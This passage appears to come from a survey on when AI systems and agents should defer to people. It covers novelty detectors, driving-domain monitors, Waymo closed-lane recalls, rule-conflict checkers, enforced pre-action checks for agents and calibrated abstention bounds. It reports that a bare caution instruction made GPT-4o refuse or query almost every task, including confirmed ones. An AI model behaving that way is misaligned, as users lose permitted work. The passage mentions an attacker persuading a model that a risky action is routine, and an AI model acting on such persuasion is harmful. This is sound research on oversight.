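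The reply doesn't solve the problem of the dogs. A classifier whose only classes are airplanes, cats and trucks will always mislabel a dog, so it should defer on every one. A separate alarm was supposed to catch these mistakes when the classifier is confident. But the distance score doesn't distinguish a dog from an ordinary cat, and where their features overlap, neither can a score computed from the logits.

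It's also hard to say what would be unfamiliar to an agent built on a language model. The flood evacuee's request to the pharmacy agent is in plain English, and the model's training data, drawn from a large part of the web, includes countless sentences about floods and lost medicines. When the agent searches for the evacuee's record, the empty result is ordinary text too. Only the combination is new, so a detector that scored each message separately could miss it, and could still raise an alarm over a routine request with a misspelt drug name. Training a model to estimate its own chance of error, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids having to define what is unfamiliar, but it needs cases with known answers.

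### Eleven false alarms for every real one

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel cases are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are novel, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It catches 90 of the 100 novel cases. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are real, or one in twelve. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

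*P*(novel | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one novel case with one ordinary case, regardless of how common each is. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.965, which would look excellent.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more novel cases. The table below shows this tradeoff for the same detector. The last column uses the pharmacy's earlier costs, 100 for a wrong action and 5 for a question. It assumes that the agent gets 40 per cent of novel cases wrong and the pharmacist 2 per cent, and that the two are equally accurate on ordinary cases.

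| False-alarm rate | Novel cases caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Net saving from asking at every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% | −1,980 |
| 5% | 82 | 495 | 14% | 231 |
| 1% | 59 | 99 | 37% | 1,452 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% | 940 |

With these costs, the detector that catches 90 per cent of novel cases is worse than no detector, and the best of the four settings misses 41 novel cases. If a wrong action cost 1,000, the setting with 1,080 alarms would save the most, even with eleven false alarms for each real one. The calculation assumes that the pharmacist reads the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which is doubtful.

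Image classifiers often do worse than this example. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores missed an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures when the threshold accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. A pharmacy with such a detector would get 495 false alarms and catch fewer than 40 of its 100 novel cases, and asking at every alarm would not be worthwhile.

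### Checking declared conditions

Developers can also write down the conditions the system needs and check whether they hold, instead of having a system learn what looks normal. Engineers of self-driving cars call the full set of conditions the operational design domain. It may include types of road, a maximum speed, the weather and the area the car's maps cover. For each condition, the engineers choose a source of evidence, such as a rain sensor or the car's position on a map. A monitor, a program separate from the one that drives, checks this evidence before and during a trip. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a response the engineers chose beforehand, such as slowing down, contacting a remote operator or stopping somewhere safe.

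The refill agent could have a monitor too. Its domain might require that the patient has a record, that the prescribing clinic can be reached and that the drug is in the current catalogue. The evacuee's request fails the first two requirements, even if the message looks ordinary. The alarm also shows which requirements failed, so the pharmacist can start with the missing record instead of wondering why a score was low. A misspelling doesn't trigger the monitor because it checks only the listed requirements.

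The way developers phrase the list affects which new situations the monitor catches. A list of forbidden circumstances, such as floods and power cuts, covers only the disasters that somebody foresaw. A requirement that a record exist also covers unforeseen disasters that make the record unavailable. The monitor still misses any new situation that meets all the requirements. It can also raise needless alarms. For example, a newly launched drug will fail the catalogue check if nobody has updated the catalogue.

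A monitor is also limited by the evidence it has. A car can easily check whether it is on a freeway, because it needs only a map and its position. Checking that no lane ahead is closed is harder, because the car must recognise cones and signs, which it may do badly.

### What Waymo's cars recognised

The robotaxi company Waymo had trouble with closed freeway lanes throughout 2026. These situations may have been unfamiliar to the cars, but the rule against driving into a closed lane is clear. A car that drives into one anyway may have failed to recognise the closure, or may have recognised it and responded badly. A better detector would help only if the car had failed to recognise the closure.

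The clearest evidence of failed recognition is a set of six incidents in Phoenix in April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator in July, states that the company's cars "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said that in those cases the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is a sensible use of an uncertain signal. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone.

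*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the California Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week, despite the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

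It is uncertain whether the cars recognised the closures in November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That description would fit a car that never detected the cones, detected them too late, or detected them but misjudged which lanes they closed. The incidents show that Waymo's earlier remedy was inadequate, but the cars may still have detected something unusual.

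Waymo's trouble with floods shows that detection alone is not enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The car had the information it needed but responded wrongly. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps (NHTSA's recall acknowledgement, 2026). In November it imposed a more drastic limit, taking its cars off freeways nationwide. A car can comply with that limit without recognising traffic cones, but passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority on which no lane was closed.

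## Can a system recognise that its rules do not settle a case?

The traveller's request for an early refill of an anti-seizure drug is familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reveal that the pharmacy's rules conflict over it. To notice the conflict, the refill agent has to examine its rules as well as the request.

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) precisely define what the agent would look for. They studied the standards for 5G mobile networks, which prescribe how equipment should react to each message. Suppose a device in state *s* receives message *m*, and let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states the standard allows. The case is settled if this set has exactly one member. It is a gap if the set is empty because no rule applies, and a fork if it has two or more members because the text permits several readings.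 The traveller's case is a contradiction, because rules do apply but together they exclude every option.

A missing rule leaves no text to search for, so somebody has to think of the particular state and message it should have covered. Dang and colleagues had language models work through 36 procedures using a structured list of what a standard can leave open, such as whether a rule applies, what effect it has and which step comes first. Two experts accepted 185 of the 197 resulting gaps and forks, and 60 of them made two independent implementations behave differently. For example, when a command contained an out-of-date session number, one implementation closed a single session and the other cut off the device's entire connection.

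Without the structured list, fewer than half of the models' findings held up, and in a third of them the models mistook freedom that the standard deliberately grants for a defect. An agent with the same habit would keep asking people about choices they had meant to leave to it.

### A monitor with a third verdict

Engineers can write a rule as a logical formula and have a monitor check each event against it while the system runs. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors that return one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the events so far satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise.

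In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats a routine step until either an error or a success occurs, and after that only routine steps are possible. The rule is that no error may occur. The monitor returns "?" until one of the two events occurs, then "false" for an error or "true" for a success, and that verdict never changes.

The monitor returns this kind of "?" because the verdict depends on events that haven't happened yet, not because the rule is unclear, so a person could not supply the answer any sooner. For some rules, the monitor can keep returning "?" forever. One example is a rule that every customer request must eventually get an answer. A pharmacy that hasn't replied after a year might still reply tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation. Adding a 24-hour deadline solves this. An algorithm can determine in advance whether a definite verdict will always remain possible,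 so engineers can find and rewrite such rules before deploying the system.

A monitor can also fail to reach a verdict because it can't observe the events that matter. If a faulty run and a healthy run look identical to it, waiting longer won't help. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds an "undefined" verdict for cases where no continuation of the run would let the monitor tell whether the rule is satisfied or violated. An agent could treat this verdict as a reason to ask a person for the missing fact.

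None of these verdicts covers doubt about what a word means. A monitor for the rule "no vehicles in the park" receives events that another component has already labelled "vehicle enters" or "no vehicle enters". When a child arrives with an electric toy car, that component decides whether the car counts as a vehicle, and the monitor then returns a definite verdict based on the label.

### Searching the rules for conflicts

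Programmers can also look for conflicts between rules. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for legislation that treats a law as a general case followed by exceptions. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool for testing programs written in this language. It explains that an expression can have an empty value, and that it produces a conflict error if two exceptions apply at once, even if both lead to the same result.

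A programmer translating the pharmacy's rules might make refusal the general case and write the rule about dangerous interruptions as an exception to it. The program would then approve the traveller's refill without any error, because the programmer has ranked two rules that the company never ranked. If the programmer instead writes both rules as exceptions to a neutral starting point, the program reports a conflict and the agent can pass it to a pharmacist. A formal check can therefore find this conflict only if the programmer's translation preserves it.

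*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker for rules that lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers write in a restricted form of English. A typical rule requires a care robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. The checker converts the rules to logic and searches for a situation in which the robot can't obey all of them. For instance, a rule that protects privacy may conflict with one that accommodates claustrophobia, but only when a patient insists on keeping the curtains open while dressing. Across nine projects with 233 rules, the teams found 62 problems, including redundant and overly restrictive rules as well as conflicts.

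The same family of tools can look for missing rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) calls a set of rules insufficient if a system can follow all of them and still do something undesirable. Somebody has to describe the undesirable behaviour before the check can run. The solver can then find combinations of circumstances that no drafter imagined, but only by combining events and measurements that the drafters listed. If the list includes open curtains but not glass doors, the solver can't find a case in which passers-by see a patient through a glass door.

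### Checking what an action requires

An agent can check the preconditions of its next action without analysing the whole rulebook. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this informed abstention. The agent pauses before a tool call, names the unmet condition and takes a specific step to resolve it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of unmet condition.

In a specification gap, the action lacks a required input. Someone tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the company employs two Sarahs and the payment form also requires a reason. The agent should ask for clarification, naming exactly the missing items. (A "specification" here is the list of inputs that a tool needs, so the company's written policy may have no gap at all.)

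In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm a fact that the next step depends on. For example, it has sent a command to restart a server but doesn't know whether the server is running again. It should make one limited check and hand the matter to a person if the check fails.

An authority gap arises when an action would make a commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved, such as paying a $5,000 bonus. The agent should prepare the payment, state exactly what it is about to do, and ask for approval or hand over the decision. The company decides in advance which actions need approval, because a model might misjudge what is sensitive, or an attacker might persuade it that a risky action is routine.

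Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put these checks in a program that intercepts every tool call, so the agent can't skip them. A separate language model, which receives the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, judges whether the user has given approval. They tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and computer operations. The agent should have stopped in 120 scenarios, where a precondition was missing, and acted in the other 24, where the user had supplied everything. The table shows results for four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of hazardous actions blocked, then the percentage of authorised tasks completed.

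| Model | No instruction to pause | Instruction to be careful | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With enforced checks, all seven models blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and completed 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks. A written instruction alone had erratic effects. It made GPT-4o refuse or query almost everything, including tasks the user had just confirmed.

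The usability figures are less certain than the safety figures. They rest on 24 scenarios per model, so each scenario accounts for about four percentage points. The agents with enforced checks also received an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which may account for much of the recovery from 4 to 92 per cent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the 9 to 12.5 per cent of hazardous scenarios that the checks missed to agents that stopped on their own before calling a tool. If so, those agents did no harm, but they also left no record of why they had stopped.

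Somebody has to list the preconditions of every tool, which is manageable for a payroll system but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools. Approval may also be informal or disputed, as when people approve things by word of mouth or two departments each claim the right to decide.

In the pharmacy, these checks would help with the flood evacuee. The missing record is a verification gap, so the agent would search once more and then hand the case to a pharmacist. But the traveller's request would pass the checks. The agent has the customer's name, the drug and a valid prescription, and the company has authorised it to process refills. The only thing missing is a decision about which rule takes priority, and the checks would catch that only if somebody had marked early refills of listed drugs as needing approval.

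### Disagreement among interpreters

Asking a language model whether the rules settle a case may not give a reliable answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when choosing between values. On abstract comparisons, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. In concrete dilemmas, some models still did so nearly every time, while others almost always picked a side. These questions were about values, not a rulebook, but an answer that a model gives to almost everything can't separate clear cases from unclear ones.

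An alternative is to collect several interpretations of a rule and compare them. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each safety requirement for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver then searched for a situation that one translation allowed and another prohibited. In their example, a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the translations differ on whether 33°C and 40°C themselves are acceptable. The method flagged 12 of 64 requirements. The model rewrote all 12 until its translations agreed. Agreement shows only that the new wording is clear, not that it matches what the engineers wanted, so Hall and Eiers pass the result to a person for review.

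A system can also use the difference between two readings of a rule to form a specific question. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a policy on login credentials that could apply at all times or only to requests that arrive. The method checks whether the context permits the weaker reading or requires the stronger one. If it does neither, the system asks which was meant. A person can answer that question much faster than a general request to clarify the policy.

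In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They generated over 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, a language model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then used it to score every answer.

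If *r*ᵢᵛ is the score of model *i* on value *v*, the disagreement among a group of models *M* on request *x* is

*D*(*x*, *M*) = max over the two values *v* of the standard deviation of {*r*ᵢᵛ : *i* in *M*}.

Suppose five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on the first value and 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on the second. The standard deviation is about 2 for the first and below 0.5 for the second, so *D* is about 2. Zhang and colleagues counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

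To find out whether disagreement indicates a problem with the rules, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with the document, and an answer failed if a majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios with high disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with low disagreement. The researchers reason that when five models try quite different answers and none complies, the document itself may be at fault. Some of these scenarios did contain contradictions, such as when the principle of assuming good intentions favours granting a request but a safety principle opposes it.

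The judges often differed too. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. If one judge's objection had been enough for a failure, the failure rate would have been 49.4 per cent instead of 9.7 per cent. The exact rate therefore depends heavily on how one combines the judges' verdicts, although their disagreement is also a sign that the document is unclear.

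Treating disagreement between models as an alarm would produce many doubtful warnings. In about 90 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one OpenAI model gave an answer that passed. Sometimes every answer passed, as when a user wanted instructions for making weapons from household items for self-defence. All the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The Model Spec permitted both kinds of refusal, so an agent wouldn't need to ask anyone which to give. The scenarios were also artificial dilemmas, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests fall outside the Model Spec.

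Xie and colleagues also object that models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec, if any, shaped a particular model. Their method, VeriSpec, looks for contradictions in the text without observing how models behave. It also keeps the rules in English, because a translation into logic can lose the difference between "must", "should" and "may".

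Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules, which can be paired in over 80,000 ways, but most of the pairs concern unrelated matters. They therefore sorted the rules by topic and level of authority into 32 groups. A language model then searched each group for contradictions and had to support each one it reported with an example and an argument that the two rules were incompatible. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed the five contradictions among them. In one, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing, with no comments. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

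Requiring arguments made a large difference. When the researchers used the same groups but asked the model only for contradictions, it reported 221, of which three were real. When they gave a model the whole document at once, review confirmed none of the contradictions it reported. The full method cost about $56, so a company could afford to repeat it whenever its rules change. However, nobody knows how many contradictions the method missed, and it compares only two rules at a time. The search also covered the August 2026 version of the document, which OpenAI has since reorganised.

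### The objective as evidence

The methods so far take the rules as written and look for defects in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

Their example is a robot that must cross a landscape to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes an objective that rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises walking on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she gives it no penalty. In the real world the shortest route crosses lava, and a robot that takes the objective literally will walk into it.

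Suppose the robot scores a path ξ by counting the squares of each terrain, φ(ξ), and multiplying the counts by weights. Write *v* for the weights Alice stated, *w* for the weights she actually wants and *M* for the landscape she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose weights that produce good behaviour in that landscape:

*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β E[*w*ᵀφ(ξ)]).

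The expectation is over the paths the robot would take in *M* if it followed *v*, and a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of *w* from *v*. Alice's landscape contains no lava, so every path there has a lava count of zero, and the formula gives the same result for any lava weight in *w*. Her objective therefore contains no evidence about lava, even though it assigns lava a specific weight.

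In an invented example of how the robot can use this uncertainty, it must choose between a straight route of six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour of ten steps on dirt. Each step subtracts 1 point. Alice may want each lava square to add 10 points, add nothing or subtract 10, and these three possibilities are equally likely.

| Intended weight of a lava square | Value of the straight route | Value of the detour |
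|---|---|---|
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |

The straight route has the better average, −6 versus −10, so a robot that maximises the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. The method worked well when the objective depended directly on the robot's raw observations, even without a lava sensor. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. The other robots did worse because it was harder to work out what Alice might want, and how uncertain to be about it, from terrain that the classifier had already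 labelled.

The cautious rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the two unknown squares held gold, the numbers in the table would be the same and the robot would still walk around them. If the robot asked Alice and she revealed the weight, it could take the better route in each row and average about −0.7 instead of −6. It should therefore ask if the penalty for a question is less than about 5.3 points.

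Later work added such questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks its designer to compare possible objectives, choosing the comparisons that would reveal most about the true one. This method substantially outperformed the original in new environments. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. If a person's demonstrations show little concern for the distance to a laptop, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have thought about it. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind.

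Inverse reward design can cast doubt on a clearly worded rule, which a search for contradictions can't do. If the people who banned vehicles from the park had considered only traffic, their rule would be weak evidence of what they wanted done about a truck on a pedestal. But the method needs a record of the situations that the rule's writers considered. Alice's robot has a map, but a company's policy may come with only a few worked examples. The true objective also has to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no objective in their simple family close to what Alice wants.

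### When every check finds the rule clear

Comparing interpretations fails when all the interpreters make the same mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, so disagreement was low, yet the judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's instructions to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. The Model Spec's commitment to factual accuracy might support the refusals, but that would mean its rules conflict, and measuring disagreement did not reveal the conflict. Five translations by a single model, as in the dialysis study, are even more likely to share a mistake, because the model tends to choose the most common reading of a phrase.

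Clear rules can also produce a result that their authors would reject. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy to refill her blood-pressure tablets, which run out on Friday. She has a valid prescription with refills left, but she mentions in the same message that she has just found out she is pregnant, and some blood-pressure drugs can harm a fetus. The pharmacy's rule requires approval, and no other rule conflicts with it. The agent has all the information the rule requires and the authority to act. If several language models were asked what the rules require, they would all correctly answer "approve".

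Inverse reward design might flag the request, if the company kept a record of the cases it considered and none involved pregnancy. But it might equally flag a customer who mentions a new job, if nobody had considered that either. The agent can't tell from the rules which of these facts matters, so it needs some medical knowledge.

A language model has much of that knowledge, and the agent could use it by asking whether the people who wrote the rule would want this result. For the pregnant customer, they would probably want the agent to check with a pharmacist first. This approach gives the agent more freedom to doubt clear rules, so it will ask unnecessary questions. It also still fails if every model overlooks the same danger. The pharmacy could estimate how often that happens by having pharmacists review a random sample of unflagged requests.

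## What can be proved about a system that asks for help?

Suppose pharmacists check a random sample of 300 requests that the refill agent decided by itself, and find no mistakes. The agent's true error rate may still be above zero, but a high error rate would make this result unlikely. If the agent got 1 per cent of such requests wrong, the chance of 300 correct decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The pharmacy can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

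This guarantee holds only while future requests resemble the ones the pharmacists checked. Computer scientists have also proved results that hold even if an adversary picks the cases, but only under strong assumptions about the reviewer.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

The same reasoning can set the point at which a system defers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure for language models that answer questions. The developers set aside questions with known answers, called calibration data, and record the model's uncertainty score on each one and whether its answer was wrong. At a threshold *t*, the model answers only questions that score *t* or lower. The developers count the calibration questions that meet this condition, *n*, and the wrong answers among them, *k*, and use these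 counts to calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk. They then pick the highest threshold whose bound is no greater than their target, α.

The exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which *k* or fewer mistakes in *n* cases would have only a small probability γ. With no mistakes it is

*B* = 1 − γ^(1/*n*),

which gives 0.99 per cent for 300 cases and a γ of 0.05. Three mistakes in 300 would raise it to about 2.6 per cent. A simpler formula, *k*/*n* + √(log(1/γ)/2*n*), gives 7.1 per cent for the same 300 clean cases, so the choice of formula matters a great deal when data are scarce.

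The more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. To keep the total chance of being misled within δ, the developer can fix *K* thresholds in advance and test each at γ = δ/*K*. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 300 clean cases doubles to 2 per cent. Dong and Shinnou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either returns a threshold that meets the target or returns none.

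Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven language models. On a set of common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8 per cent wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 5 per cent, it answered 66 per cent of the questions and got 4.4 per cent of those wrong. Vicuna-7B got 41 per cent wrong when it answered everything, and the method found no threshold for it at that target in any of 100 random splits of the data. The method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in 14 splits, but the average error rate in those splits was 5.5 per cent, above the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts the 86 splits without a threshold as successes. But for a company that has just obtained a threshold, the relevant error rate is the one from the 14 splits that produced one. The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because Dong and Shinnou tried every observed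 score as a threshold without dividing δ by *K*.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the guarantee from conformal abstention limits the chance that a system releases a wrong answer to a question, not the selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has a selective risk of 50 per cent, but it releases a wrong answer to only 5 per cent of questions.

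In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in a published rule for controlling selective risk. For a target error rate α, the rule adds 1 − α for each wrong answer the system would have given and subtracts α for each correct one, then takes the highest threshold at which the total is low enough. With a target of 5 per cent, one wrong answer cancels 19 correct ones. The total goes up and down as the threshold rises, so the highest threshold that passes may have passed by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which the rule exceeds its target even though all the data come from one source. Their repair starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe by a margin, and lets the calibration data raise it by only a limited number of cases. The guarantee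 still holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, not for the particular threshold they ended up with.

### Why novel cases escape the guarantee

All these proofs assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled pack. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that conformal risk control, a widely used method of this family, needs no other assumption about where the data come from. Such guarantees are therefore very general, but they depend entirely on the cases being exchangeable.

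The bound can fail if the mix of requests changes after calibration. Suppose the pharmacists checked their 300 refills before a flood, and the agent's true error rate on such requests is 1 per cent. After the flood, evacuees send 5 per cent of the requests that the agent decides, and it gets 40 per cent of theirs wrong. Its selective risk is now 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or about 3 per cent, which is three times the bound. The calibration data contained no evacuees, so it could not have shown this risk.

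Novel cases are a problem even when the assumption holds. Suppose one request in a thousand is novel and always has been. The bound is valid, but a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no novel requests. The agent could get every novel request wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points to its selective risk. The pharmacy could recalibrate the agent on evacuees' requests, but only after pharmacists had decided a few hundred of them, by which time such requests would no longer be novel.

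Calibration data also need correct answers, and for evacuees without records the company has never settled what those are.

### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of calibrated asking with a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

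The researchers set the cutoff using 400 practice scenarios in which they had marked the correct option. For a success rate of 85 per cent, the basic method takes the highest cutoff that the correct option reached in at least 341 of them. The correct option in a new scenario from the same source then has at least an 85 per cent chance of surviving. Ren and colleagues lowered the cutoff slightly, keeping more options, so that the success rate holds with 99 per cent confidence for the particular 400 scenarios they drew. This avoids the averaging in Wang and colleagues' guarantee.

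In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one data point and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. A cutoff based on those scores covers the entire sequence.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a target of 75 per cent, the robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58 per cent of the steps and in 92 per cent of the trials. With a simpler method that had the same planning accuracy, it needed help at 72 per cent of the steps.

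In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent, but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also depends on a text description that includes every relevant object and a person who always answers correctly. If the description leaves out the metal bowl, the robot detects no ambiguity and doesn't ask.

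The guarantee doesn't require a good language model, because a calibrated system makes up for a poor model by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was oddly biased towards the options labelled D and E, the planner still met its target, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of scenarios instead of 67.

### Learning without guessing

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that can't assume new cases will resemble old ones. An adversary picks each case, and the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it sees the answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen δ. The learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

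Imagine a machine with a speed setting between 0 and 1. Settings up to some limit are safe and higher ones are not, but the learner doesn't know the limit. It knows that 0.3 is safe and 0.6 is unsafe, so it can approve 0.2 and refuse 0.7, although it has seen neither before. If someone requests 0.45, it must ask for help, because the limit could be on either side. If 0.45 turns out to be safe, the doubtful range shrinks to the settings between 0.45 and 0.6.

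This is an example of what Li, Littman and Walsh call the enumeration algorithm. The learner lists every rule that might be true, answers when all the remaining rules agree, and asks when they don't. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with *H* rules asks at most *H* − 1 questions. If the speed limit is a whole number of hundredths, 30 limits from 0.30 to 0.59 are still possible, so the learner will ask at most 29 more questions. It would need only five if it could choose which settings to ask about, but an adversary can request 0.31, then 0.32, and so on. If the speed limit can be any number, the adversary can always find another setting inside the gap, so there is no maximum number of questions.

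A system that knows the form of the rule can need far fewer questions. In the paper's example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. The owner knows that one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, a peacemaker, is there too, but doesn't know who these two are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible crowds, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to ask about each. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 questions.

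A system that must never be wrong may have to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose a rule approves a request only if certain conditions hold, and the learner doesn't know which of *n* possible conditions matter. A learner that may guess will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(*n*/2), or about a million for 40 conditions. If mistakes are easy to repair, guessing is clearly better.

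The true rule must also be on the learner's list. If it isn't, all the remaining rules may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer without asking. The learner may detect that its list is inadequate if a human's answer rules out every candidate, but it gets such answers only when it asks. Waismann argued in his work on open texture that people cannot list every possibility in advance, so a learner that handles words like "vehicle" or "harm" cannot count on a complete list.

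### Either constant questions or near-certain catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent make mistakes as long as these don't add up to a catastrophe, by which they mean any harm that nobody can repair. At each step *t* the agent sees a case *x*ₜ and either takes an action *y*ₜ or asks the reviewer, whom they call a mentor. Write μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) for the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

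μ₁(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ₂(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ_T(*x*_T, *y*_T).

Small risks build up quickly when the probabilities of staying safe at each step are multiplied together, so the total loss has to shrink towards zero. Most theories of learning require this only of the average loss per step.

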